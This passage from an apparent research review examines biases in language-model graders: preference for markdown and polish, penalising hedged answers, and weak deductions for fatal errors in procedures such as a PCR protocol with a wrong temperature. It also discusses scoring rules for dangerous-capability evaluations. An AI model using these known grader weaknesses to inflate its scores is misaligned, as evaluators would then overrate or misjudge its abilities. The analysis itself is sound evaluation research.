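Graders may prefer markdown because it makes answers easier to use, which would at least partly justify the preference. Soumik suggests this for technical topics, where the graders' preference for markdown was generally strongest. The human check counts against this explanation overall, but the paper doesn't break down the human verdicts by topic, so people, like the graders, may have preferred markdown for mathematics.

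Another possible explanation is that graders learn the preference from the human choices in their training data, as Saito and colleagues suggested for length. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model graders. That finding fits the explanation but doesn't test it, since people and models could share a bias for different reasons.

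Park and colleagues came closer to a test by training two copies of Llama-3-8B as graders, one on 268,000 examples of preference data and the other on the same data plus 8,504 pairs in which the wrong answer had an appealing style. They assumed that the biases come from training data and that examples of well-written wrong answers would reduce them.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Concreteness pairs right | All six bias types right |
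|---|---|---|
| No grading data | 54% | 51% |
| Preference data | 93% | 66% |
| Preference data and counterexamples | 100% | 85% |

The counterexamples clearly helped overall, but they changed only two verdicts on concreteness, where ordinary preference data had already produced nearly all the improvement. If human preferences were the main source of concreteness bias, more training on them should have made it worse. More likely, the model learned to compare answers and became better at detecting errors of every kind.

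Park and colleagues also suspect that some graders learned to prefer GPT-4's style because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in their training data. In the counterexamples, GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers. The improvement could come from this or from practice at rejecting errors, and Park and colleagues say they can't tell which. They also warn that training on counterexamples can create the opposite bias.

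A third possibility is that a language model may score text higher when it is familiar, meaning that the model assigns it a high probability. Fluent prose is usually more predictable than clumsy prose, and markdown is familiar to models that often write in it. Neither Soumik nor Park and colleagues measured these probabilities. A test would check whether they predict a grader's choices between paired texts with the same content and formatting.

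### When the detail is part of the procedure

An exact number is often decorative in a chat answer but may be the most important part of a step in a procedure, so a grader of procedures should reward exact values if they are correct.

The cake flour recipe could have any of these instructions:

- Replace a little of the flour with cornstarch.
- Replace two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch.
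- Replace twelve tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch.

A recipe might call for two tablespoons of cornstarch in a one-cup mixture. "A little" cornstarch would be a vague instruction, but an experienced cook might guess well. "Twelve tablespoons" looks as precise as "two tablespoons", but would make the mixture three-quarters cornstarch. A good grader would rank "two tablespoons" first and "twelve tablespoons" last. A grader that treats exact values as a sign of expertise without checking them would score those two equally, and both above "a little".

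This is an inference from experiments on chat answers and general questions, none of which changed the quantities in a procedure. Procedures may be harder to grade. Park and colleagues kept only pairs whose wrong answer they all agreed was objectively wrong. Nothing in the wording of a recipe shows that 200 °C should have been 160 °C. The grader has to know the right temperature or have it in a reference answer, so a high score on the concreteness pairs doesn't show that it can check a protocol.

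Each exact value a procedure states is another chance to be wrong. If a procedure states ten values and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time. With three values, the chance is 73%. The procedure with ten values looks more expert, and leaving some out won't make it work if it needs all ten. But a model that has learned how protocols usually look can fill in every value without knowing any of the correct ones, so a grader that rewards looking expert would overstate what the model can do.

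An evaluator could test for this by giving a grader the three cake flour instructions and a fourth that adds useless precision, such as sifting the flour from a height of 14 centimetres. If twelve tablespoons outscores "a little", or if the 14 centimetres raises the score, the grader is rewarding precision for its own sake. The evaluator could test for jargon in the same way, since "Execute the uptime utility in a terminal session" and "type uptime in the terminal" describe the same action and should get the same score.

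Formatting is less of a problem when every procedure being compared is a numbered list. It could matter a lot when one model writes lists and another writes paragraphs, since four of Soumik's five graders would tend to favor the lists even if the steps were identical. Numbering helps people keep their place and can make the order of steps clearer, but it doesn't fix omissions, such as a recipe that leaves out the cornstarch.

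## Confident wording and expressions of doubt

Two recipes can give the same instruction and differ only in how sure they sound. "Bake the cake at 180 °C for 30 minutes" sounds more confident when it follows "I am certain that you should" and less confident when it follows "I'm not sure, but". Phrases that add certainty are called strengtheners, and those that express doubt are called weakeners or hedges.

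In several tests, graders marked down hedged answers. There is much less evidence that they reward expressions of certainty, and in the first direct test they usually preferred wording with neither.

Confident-tone bias concerns only the wording of an answer, which is separate from the grader's confidence in its own verdict. A grader can be sure that a hesitantly worded answer is right. One way to measure a grader's confidence is to run it several times on the same answer and see how much its verdicts vary. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of grading in 23 languages, did this with five verdicts per answer. Graders tended to give higher scores in the languages where their verdicts varied more, so a high score doesn't mean the grader was sure.

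### Hedged answers to trivia questions

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, which its researchers believe was the first test of how expressions of confidence or doubt affect graders. They took the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that language models used most often and had GPT-4o insert them into answers without changing the content.

One part of EMBER has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and the New Bing chatbot gave to trivia questions. Each answer comes in plain, strengthened and hedged versions. The grader sees the question, a reference answer and one version, and decides whether that version is correct. This is close to checking a single rubric item. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each grader accepted.

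| Grader | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% |

All five graders accepted correct answers less often when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 points even though its prompt included the right answer.

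The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that prefers answers with markers, but the paper's main table appears to swap that grader's results for correct and incorrect answers. The figures above combine the appendix's separate results for the two sets of questions, and in them GPT-4 Turbo follows the same pattern as the other graders.

Hedging made graders reject more wrong answers too. Llama-3-8B rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers in the plain version, 62% in the strengthened version and 87% in the hedged one. It also rejected about half of the correct answers when they were hedged, so it had not become better at spotting errors.

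Some of the effect may come from the particular phrases used. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" accounts for 10% of the weakeners, and a grader could take it for a refusal even when an answer follows. "Seems unlikely" accounts for another 7% and could reverse the meaning of a sentence. The researchers checked the answers by hand and adjusted about 2% of them, but some of these problems may remain.

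### Plain wording beats confident wording

The other part of EMBER uses pairwise grading. It has 823 instructions, such as to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds, each with a right and a wrong answer. Either answer can be plain, confidently worded or hedged, which gives nine combinations. The graders saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the right answer in four of the combinations.

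| Grader | Both plain | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong strengthened | Right strengthened, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 47% | 52% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

Graders did not always prefer more confident wording. Every grader chose a hedged right answer least often when the wrong answer was worded plainly, not when it was worded confidently. Giving the right answer more confident wording also made graders less likely to choose it.

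One possible reason is that the strengtheners made the prose clumsy. One of EMBER's right answers reads, unnaturally, "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A plain statement also sounds fairly sure already, so a strengthener may add little except words. Text that a model wrote confidently from the start might do better.

The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won 22.8% of the time. That drop of 36 points is about twice the largest drop for the same grader in the table. In an ordinary comparison both answers may be right, so there is often less besides tone to distinguish them.

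People seem less sensitive to hedging. Nine people marked 100 of the trivia answers with the reference in front of them, three per version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and strengthened versions and 87.0% on the hedged one. Over all 2,000 answers, right and wrong, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and Llama-3-70B's by about 1. The human test is good evidence that people differ from GPT-4o, but too small to show that they differ from Llama-3-70B.

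The researchers also tried two changes to Llama-3-70B's prompt and concluded that both made it more robust. Their figures are more mixed than that:

| Prompt | Drop on correct trivia answers when hedged | Drop in pairs when only the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 points | 16.5 points |
| Reason step by step | 13.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Warning that markers "may be deceiving" | 4.3 points | 14.2 points |

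Prompting for step-by-step reasoning halved the penalty in pairwise grading but more than quadrupled it on the trivia answers. Evaluators would need to test such a prompt in the format they plan to use.

### Assertiveness compared with other biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures confident-tone bias and eleven others with a test called JudgeBiasBench. To test for assertiveness, the researchers started with 500 pairs of answers that people had ranked, excluding any in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the worse answer sound assertive and tone down the better one. In the paper's example, the correct answer plainly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the wrong one reads "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9."

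Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept the 351 pairs in which its ranking still matched the human ranking. This filter removes pairs where the rewriting changed which answer was better. But it also removes pairs where the confident tone led Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick the worse answer, so the test may understate the bias of similar graders.

The bias rate is the share of a grader's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

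| Grader | Type | Bias rate for assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | General model | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | General model | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | General model | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 35.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Trained for grading | 26.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Trained for grading | 43.8% |
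| Auto-J-13B | Trained for grading | 45.5% |
| Prometheus-7B | Trained for grading | 68.4% |

Seven reward models, which return only a score and no text, had rates between 6.3% and 28.1%.

For the general models, assertiveness ranked seventh of the twelve biases, with an average rate of 16%. The averages were 32% for length, 26% for the order of the answers and 24% for attractive formatting, and emotional tone had the lowest at 10%. For Selene and Prometheus, assertiveness was the second-largest bias. These rankings depend partly on how heavily Gemini applied each feature, so they could change with different rewrites.

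The low rates are hard to interpret because some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to bias. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so some of its 5.9% rate for assertiveness is probably noise or a response to other changes in the text. The assertiveness test also changes both answers at once, so it can't show whether a grader rewarded the confident answer or penalised the cautious one. EMBER suggests that the penalty for caution matters more.

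Neither paper gives separate results for technical answers. In a study of job interviews, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), graders rated answers with the same technical content in either a hedged or a confident tone. Llama 70B credited 7 of 11 confident answers with at least a basic understanding, and praised 5 for exceptional competency or deep understanding. It credited no hedged answer with clear understanding. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a grader can mistake caution for a lack of technical knowledge.

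### Whether the bias has shrunk

Two graders from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4, did well on the confidence test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. For each of 500 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common falsehoods, Llama 3.3-70B rewrote a wrong answer to sound certain and a right answer to sound unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8%, and gpt-oss-120b, an older model, 92.4%. All three did much worse when the wrong answers had fake citations.

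The paper gives no results for the original answers, so some of the mistakes may have nothing to do with tone. The rewriting may also have failed in some cases. The paper's example of a hedged answer, that "nothing in particular happens" to hair and fingernails after death, contains no hedge. If many of the right answers are like this, the test mostly compares plain answers with emphatic ones, and EMBER's graders already preferred plain ones.

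In this test, the confident answer is also always the wrong one, a weakness shared with CALM's original padding test. A grader that marks down answers containing phrases like "an indisputable fact" would score well without checking anything, and Lukassen and colleagues' results for 2026 models suggest that this is a real possibility.

The paper's remedy has the same problem. Warning the graders about confidence bias raised both Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b to about 96%. But the warning also included an instruction not to penalise doubt, which pushes the graders towards the hedged answer, and that answer is always right in this test. A fair test of the warning would include pairs in which the hedged answer is wrong.

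The bias has probably shrunk in the strongest models, at least on questions they can answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 made so few mistakes that tone can't have misled it often, and on JudgeBiasBench GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But GPT-4o penalized hedged trivia answers much more than GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and the tests differ too much to show a trend from 2024 to 2026. A grader that isn't misled by confident falsehoods about hair and fingernails may still be misled when it can't determine whether a protocol is right.

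Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that confident wording shifted graders' verdicts and explanations even when the two summaries being compared were identical. They propose having the grader collect evidence before it forms a preference. The grader first writes notes on each criterion, with passages from the source text, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and ranks the summaries last. They found that this made graders much less sensitive to irrelevant cues. For a procedure, the notes could record each action with its quantity and timing.

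### When a hedge is evidence of an error

EMBER added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so a good grader would ignore them. Hedges that models write themselves are slightly informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. A grader that has no reference answer and can't judge the content might therefore be right to trust a hedged answer a little less.

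A grader shouldn't rely much on hedging to identify wrong answers. Models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11% of their right ones. A grader that rejected every hedged answer would therefore miss three-quarters of the errors and reject one in nine right answers.

No fixed deduction would suit each expression of doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models attach very different levels of internal confidence to the same phrase on different datasets. "I'm not sure" might accompany an answer that is probably wrong on hard questions but mostly reliable on easy ones. A grader with a reference answer can check the claim itself, so it has little reason to use tone as a clue.

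### Hedges that belong in a procedure

Some hedges also tell the reader what to do. Here are two versions of the same step:

- Bake the cake at 180 °C for 30 minutes. It will definitely be done.
- Bake the cake at 180 °C for about 30 minutes. Ovens vary, so push a skewer into the middle after 25 minutes, and keep baking if it comes out wet.

The second version is the better instruction, even though it sounds less sure. Someone following it in an oven that runs cool would notice that the cake was still raw and keep baking, whereas the first version would have them take it out.

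In an informative hedge, the writer states what might be wrong or how to check. The hedge in "I'm not sure, but bake the cake at 180 °C for 30 minutes" is uninformative because the reader would do the same thing without it. A grader of procedures should give credit for informative hedges and ignore uninformative ones. If it penalises both, it will favour the less careful answer.

In a laboratory procedure, "Check this concentration in a pilot run" identifies an uncertain value and gives the reader a way to test it on a small scale before running the full procedure. A grader that associates expertise with certainty may treat this hedge as a weakness. None of EMBER's 20 weakeners is an instruction to check something, so its results don't show how graders treat such hedges.

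A suggestion to check the result doesn't always deserve full marks. "Bake at a suitable temperature until done, adjusting as needed" sounds careful but leaves out the temperature and the time, possibly because the model doesn't know them. The grader should score values and checks separately, so that an answer can earn credit for suggesting a skewer test but still lose credit for omitting the temperature of 180 °C.

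In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a penalty for hedging would make a cautious model look less capable than it is. Suppose an answer meets all ten items on a rubric, and the grader accepts each one as often as GPT-4o accepted correct trivia answers with the same kind of wording. The answer would score 9.3 on average if worded plainly and 7.4 if every item were hedged. A later version of the model that had the same knowledge but didn't hedge would score almost two points higher.

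## Wrong steps against missing details

A grader can overrate a procedure that won't work in two ways. It may miss the wrong step, or it may detect the step but deduct so little that the procedure still scores well. If the grader catches an error with probability d and the scoring rule then takes off w points, the average deduction for that error is d × w points. Suppose w is 1 on a ten-point scale. A grader that catches half of such errors deducts 0.5 points on average, and one that catches them all deducts 1 point, which is the most the rule allows.

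### A classroom reaction scored on ten items

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a common classroom experiment, copies a stretch of DNA. A machine heats the sample to about 95 °C to separate the two strands, then cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the strands. It then warms the sample while an enzyme builds the copies. Repeating this about 30 times produces enough DNA to see.

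Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten items. Answer A is short and leaves out three routine details. Answer B is long and covers everything, but tells the reader to separate the strands at 65 °C.

| Rubric item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the DNA to be copied | Correct | Correct |
| Add both primers | Correct | Correct |
| Add the enzyme and the building blocks of DNA | Correct | Correct |
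| Separate the strands at about 95 °C | Correct | Wrong (65 °C) |
| Cool the sample so that the primers attach | Correct | Correct |
| Warm it so that the enzyme can copy | Correct | Correct |
| Repeat about 30 times | Correct | Correct |
| Add the buffer supplied with the enzyme | Missing | Correct |
| Mix the contents | Missing | Correct |
| Close the tube before heating | Missing | Correct |
| Additive score | 7 | 9, or 10 if the grader misses the error |

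B's temperature error is easy to miss. "Heat the sample to 65 °C to separate the strands" comes at the right point and gives the right reason, so a grader that only checks for a strand-separation step will give B credit for it.

At 65 °C most of the strands stay together and the primers can't attach, so B has essentially no chance of working. A's chances depend on whether the person following it can supply the three missing details. If that person supplies each one nine times in ten, independently, and the reaction needs all three, A works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

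So the additive score ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Even when the grader catches the error, B still wins by 9 to 7. An unbiased grader that applied the rubric exactly would give the same result, so this isn't verbosity bias.

### If the user can repair the procedure

The 73% and 0% depend on assumptions about the user, and some reasonable changes to those assumptions make B the better answer.

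| Assumption | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 73% | 0% |
| Nine users in ten know all three missing details and the tenth knows none | 90% | 0% |
| Users correct B's temperature half the time | 73% | 50% |
| Users correct B's temperature nine times in ten | 73% | 90% |
| Users supply one of A's missing details only one time in ten | 8% | 0% |
| Users never supply one of A's missing details | 0% | 0% |

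The rubric scores are the same in every row.

If users correct a wrong value as readily as they fill a gap, B is better, because it has one defect and A has three. The case for treating wrong steps as worse than missing details therefore depends on wrong steps being harder to spot, which they probably are in this example. A student with a tube labelled "buffer" on the bench will wonder what it is for, but nothing on the bench suggests that 65 °C is wrong. An experienced teacher would spot the wrong temperature at once, but would also fill in the missing details without thinking.

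Some omissions also give the reader no hint that anything is missing. Someone who has never made cake flour won't know that the recipe should have mentioned cornstarch. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a post by the laboratory software company Benchling, describes answers that sound sensible on paper but miss subtle changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. An evaluator therefore has to sort both omissions and errors into those a likely user could repair and those that would be fatal.

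### Errors, brevity and bad grammar in 2023

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), an early experiment, compared how heavily raters marked down factual errors, short answers and bad English. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and corrected the versions by hand. Each version was about 50 or 100 words long and had either no flaws or one kind of flaw. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then chose between pairs of versions. The paper's twenty "experts", who had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, did the same for a sample of 200 pairs.

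Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A version with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
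| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its GPT-4 rating by 386 points, while adding three minor errors lowered it by 276. GPT-4 also rated an answer with three major errors above a correct one with bad grammar. The experts rated the correct answer with bad grammar more than 200 points above the one with major errors, and they rated the short correct answer about the same as the long one with minor errors.

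Wu and Aji found cases where GPT-4 pointed out major errors in an answer but still preferred it to the short correct one. When they asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answer (1158) well above the answer with three minor errors (993). Much of the problem was in how GPT-4 combined accuracy with other criteria, and the prompt contributed by asking raters to consider the level of detail.

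Wu and Aji counted made-up names and incorrect numbers as minor errors. That is reasonable for advice about stress, but in procedures these are the worrying errors. B's 65 °C, for example, would count as minor because it is an incorrect number.

The human ratings are less reliable than they look in the table. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08), and both groups often chose ties, which pulls ratings towards the starting value of 1000. The models are also long out of date, so the results are useful mainly as a clear early example of a grader that detects errors but gives them little weight.

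### Planted faults in research reports

More recent graders also have trouble with single faults. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as graders of work by research agents, programs that search for information in several steps and write a long report. A language model planted one fault in each piece of work, such as a made-up finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. It changed only the chosen passage and kept the text fluent, so that graders couldn't find the fault by looking for clumsy writing. Two people checked that the fault was there and that the original didn't have it.

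The grader scored the original and the altered version separately, and was counted as correct only if the original got a strictly higher score. The best results were 45.7% for faults in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% for those in its tool use and 47.5% for those in the final report. No model led in all three categories, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 53.0% on tool use but only 19.3% on reasoning.

Ties count as failures, so these figures don't mean that the graders did worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% on 140 reasoning faults. Random scoring would have favoured the original some of the time, so Qwen3-32B must have given both versions the same score in nearly every pair, or else favoured the faulty one. The test also can't separate the two failures described at the start of this section. A grader that detected a made-up finding but still gave both versions 4 out of 5 would count as wrong,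 just like a grader that missed it.

Grading one step or passage at a time helped. The table shows how often four models using a rubric scored the original higher when they read the work this way and when they read it whole.

| Grader | Research process, whole | Research process, by step | Report, whole | Report, by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
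| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a long text dilutes the effect of one bad passage on the score. Nine good steps in a procedure could dilute the effect of a wrong 65 °C step in the same way. But graders that read the whole text did better on faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic. A grader that reads a procedure one step at a time might likewise miss that two sensible steps are in the wrong order.

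Rubrics improved grading of final reports for every model tested, by up to 33.7 points, but sometimes worsened grading of the research process, especially for weaker models.

The results show that graders can overlook a local fault in fluent text. But the faults were planted in research reports, and many of them, such as shallow reflection on earlier results, wouldn't be fatal. Graders could miss a wrong temperature in a laboratory procedure at quite a different rate.

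### Models asked to find a protocol error

Two tests of biological knowledge come closer to that case, although the models in them answer questions rather than grade. In BioLP-bench, which Ivan Ivanov published in 2024, the model has to identify which step of a laboratory protocol contains a mistake that would make the protocol fail. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* page lists only one score, 37.0%, which xAI reported for its own model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. Ivanov's human baseline, from graduate students, was 38%.

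xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) leaves BioLP-bench out. It reports 79% for the newer model on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about failed experiments, which equals the human baseline there. The models and questions differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, picking the right explanation from a list is easier than finding the error unaided, and a grader without a reference answer has to find it unaided.

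TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that aren't available online. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and made up three errors for each, along with the failed result each error would cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 48.44% for the model, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. OpenAI's comparison threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 human experts. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it.

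Astra is therefore better than most experts at this, but even the adjusted score leaves more than a third of the questions unsolved. A grader's job would be harder in one respect, because these questions reveal that something went wrong and describe the result, while someone grading answer B has no such warning. It could be easier in other respects, because the errors here are deliberately subtle and a grader with a reference answer could compare 65 °C with 95 °C.

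### The case for partial credit

Even a grader that finds all the errors needs a rule for scoring them. An additive score shows progress long before a model can produce a complete working procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten items and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each item right | Average additive score | Chance that all ten are right |
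|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per item has learned a lot, but a test that counts only perfect procedures would need many answers to detect the improvement. *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science, gives partial credit on research tasks, using a detailed rubric to assess the model's work throughout the task, not just a standalone answer.

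The additive score is less useful near the top of the scale. Raising accuracy per item from 80% to 95% adds only 1.5 points, though it makes a fully correct procedure more than five times as likely.

Another argument for partial credit is that people can repair errors. A student who follows answer B will find no copied DNA and may look up the temperature. If each failed run gives the student a 40% chance of finding the mistake, the student has a 78% chance of finding it within three failed runs. The student could also ask the model that wrote the procedure what went wrong, and TroubleshootingBench suggests that the best models are fairly good at answering. This argument is weaker when each attempt is slow or expensive, or when the failure leaves no visible sign.

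A more refined additive rubric gives some items more weight. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, used one to test how well models adapt published laboratory protocols to new experiments. A grader marks each item 0, 1 or 2, and the score is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ 2wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the mark for item i and wᵢ is its weight. The items come from changes that scientists really made, including changes to later steps that depend on the main one. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%. That figure is a share of the available points, not the share of answers that would work, and Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure results at the bench.

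Weighting the rubric items can put the PCR answers in the right order. If strand separation is worth w points and every other item is worth one, A gets 6 + w and B gets 9, so A scores higher if w is greater than 3. But whoever writes the rubric can't know which step a model will get wrong, so suppose all seven core items are worth w points and the three routine details one point each. A then gets 7w and B gets 6w + 3. A still scores higher if w is greater than 3, but with w = 4, A gets 28 points out of 31 and B gets 27, or 87%, even though B's procedure makes no DNA.

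### The case for fatal-error rules

A fatal-error rule sets the score to zero if any defect would make the procedure fail, and otherwise leaves the additive score unchanged. A would keep its 7 and B would get 0. This is less strict than requiring all ten items, which would also give A a zero for omitting details that most users can supply. The grader in *How2Everything* (Chang et al.) similarly checks a procedure for any critical failure.

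The main advantage is that other points can't make up for a fatal error. Adding a history of PCR, a list of suppliers and a troubleshooting guide to B wouldn't raise its score. This removes much of the reward for length, at least if the grader catches the error.

If the grader misses the fatal error in B, B gets 10, so detection matters far more under this rule. Suppose that 30% of a set of procedures work, and that the grader catches 60% of fatal errors and wrongly reports one in 10% of the working procedures. Out of 100 procedures, it will pass 27 that work and 28 that don't, so more than half of the procedures it passes don't work. It will also give a score of zero to three that work. With an additive rubric, each of these mistakes would have changed a score by only one point.

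Evaluators also have to decide which flaws are fatal. A wrong strand-separation temperature is an easy case, but a primer temperature that is slightly too high might reduce the amount of DNA without stopping the reaction. The answer can also depend on the user's skill and equipment, so experts may reasonably disagree.

Evaluators can test software by running it. OpenAI describes a scoring rule that relies on such testing in ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test with 16 milestones for each task. A model that achieves the final goal gets full credit, even if it didn't demonstrate every milestone. Otherwise, it gets credit for the milestones it reached. This rewards partial progress without penalising a model for an unusual route, and it works because a program checks what the model achieved. If no one has carried out a written procedure, graders can only give credit for steps that look right.

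### Reporting both scores

The simplest solution is to report the additive score and the fatal errors separately. A would get "7 out of 10, no fatal error" and B would get "9 out of 10, one fatal error (strand-separation temperature)". Averaging the additive score with a pass mark would hide the difference again.

The combination is useful in dangerous-capability evaluations because it distinguishes a model that knows little from one that is a single correction away from a working procedure. Both would get zero under a fatal-error rule alone. With only an additive score, the second might appear to have succeeded already. Naming the error also lets an expert judge how easily a user would notice and fix it.

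It probably helps to have the grader look for fatal errors in a separate pass, without asking it to consider detail or clarity, since GPT-4 ranked answers more sensibly in Wu and Aji's experiment when it judged accuracy separately from other qualities. A rubric can also include items that subtract points for particular errors, but these only cover errors its author thought of.

Experts don't need to check every verdict. Procedures with high additive scores deserve the most attention, because the fatal-error verdict changes their results the most. Missing an error in a procedure that scores 10 could make a model look fully capable, but the same mistake at a score of 2 will rarely change anyone's conclusion.

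### A test with eight versions of each procedure

To test whether good writing can outweigh a fatal error, an evaluator needs to vary the two independently. Wu and Aji's design comes close. It combined length separately with factual errors and with bad English, but it never combined factual errors with bad English, and the errors weren't meant to make a procedure fail.

A fuller test would write each procedure in eight versions, one for each combination of correct or fatally wrong, plain or polished, and short or long. For PCR, the fatally wrong versions would list 65 °C instead of 95 °C. The polished versions would have better prose, headings and technical terms, and the long ones more words, but neither change should add or remove an action, value or warning. Test designers can plant the error in a procedure known to work, as the LabCompiler researchers do with laboratory protocols. An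 expert in the procedure should then confirm that the four correct versions still work and the four wrong ones still fail.

The grader scores each version separately, and the evaluator averages the results over many procedures. The numbers here are made up to show the calculation.

| | Plain, short | Plain, long | Polished, short | Polished, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
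| Fatally wrong | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Cost of the error | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A fatal error lowers the score by an average of 1.5 points. To find the gain from polish, the evaluator subtracts each plain score from the polished score with the same length and correctness. The four differences are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, with an average of 0.95, so polish offsets 63% of the 1.5-point penalty. The same calculation for length gives a gain of 0.9 points, which offsets 60%.

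A ratio above 1 would mean that polish alone raises the score more than correcting the fatal step does. Here neither ratio reaches 1, but the two gains together reverse the ranking. The polished, long version that fails scores 7.4, while the plain, short version that works scores 7.0. The evaluator should also report how often this reversal happens in individual procedures, because an average can hide a few large reversals. In pairwise grading, the evaluator can test for the reversal directly by showing the grader these two versions in both orders.

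If the grader hardly ever catches the error, it deducts almost nothing for it on average, and the ratio of the gain from polish to that deduction becomes huge or meaningless. Reports should therefore always give the average deduction alongside the ratio. Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. If the gain from polish varies between procedures with a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 procedures will give an average accurate to within about 0.55 points either way. That is enough to show that a gain of 0.95 points isn't zero, but not enough to estimate the ratio precisely.

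The bottom row of the table also helps to distinguish errors the grader missed from errors it penalized too lightly. If the grader always caught the error but deducted too little, the number of points lost would be small but about the same in all four columns. Instead, it falls from 2.0 to 0.9 as the writing gets longer and more polished, which suggests that the grader is missing the error more often. Scores near the top of the scale could produce a similar pattern, because a good version has little room to score higher.

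With a ten-item rubric, the evaluator can check whether polish hid the error by comparing the two versions' marks for strand separation. It did if the grader withholds that point from the plain version but awards it to the polished one. If the grader withholds the point from both and the polished version still scores higher overall, the extra points came from other items.

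## Graders tested on laboratory protocols

Researchers have compared graders of laboratory procedures with experts and with each other. None of these studies changed an answer's length, style or tone while keeping its content the same, so none directly measured verbosity, style or confident-tone bias.

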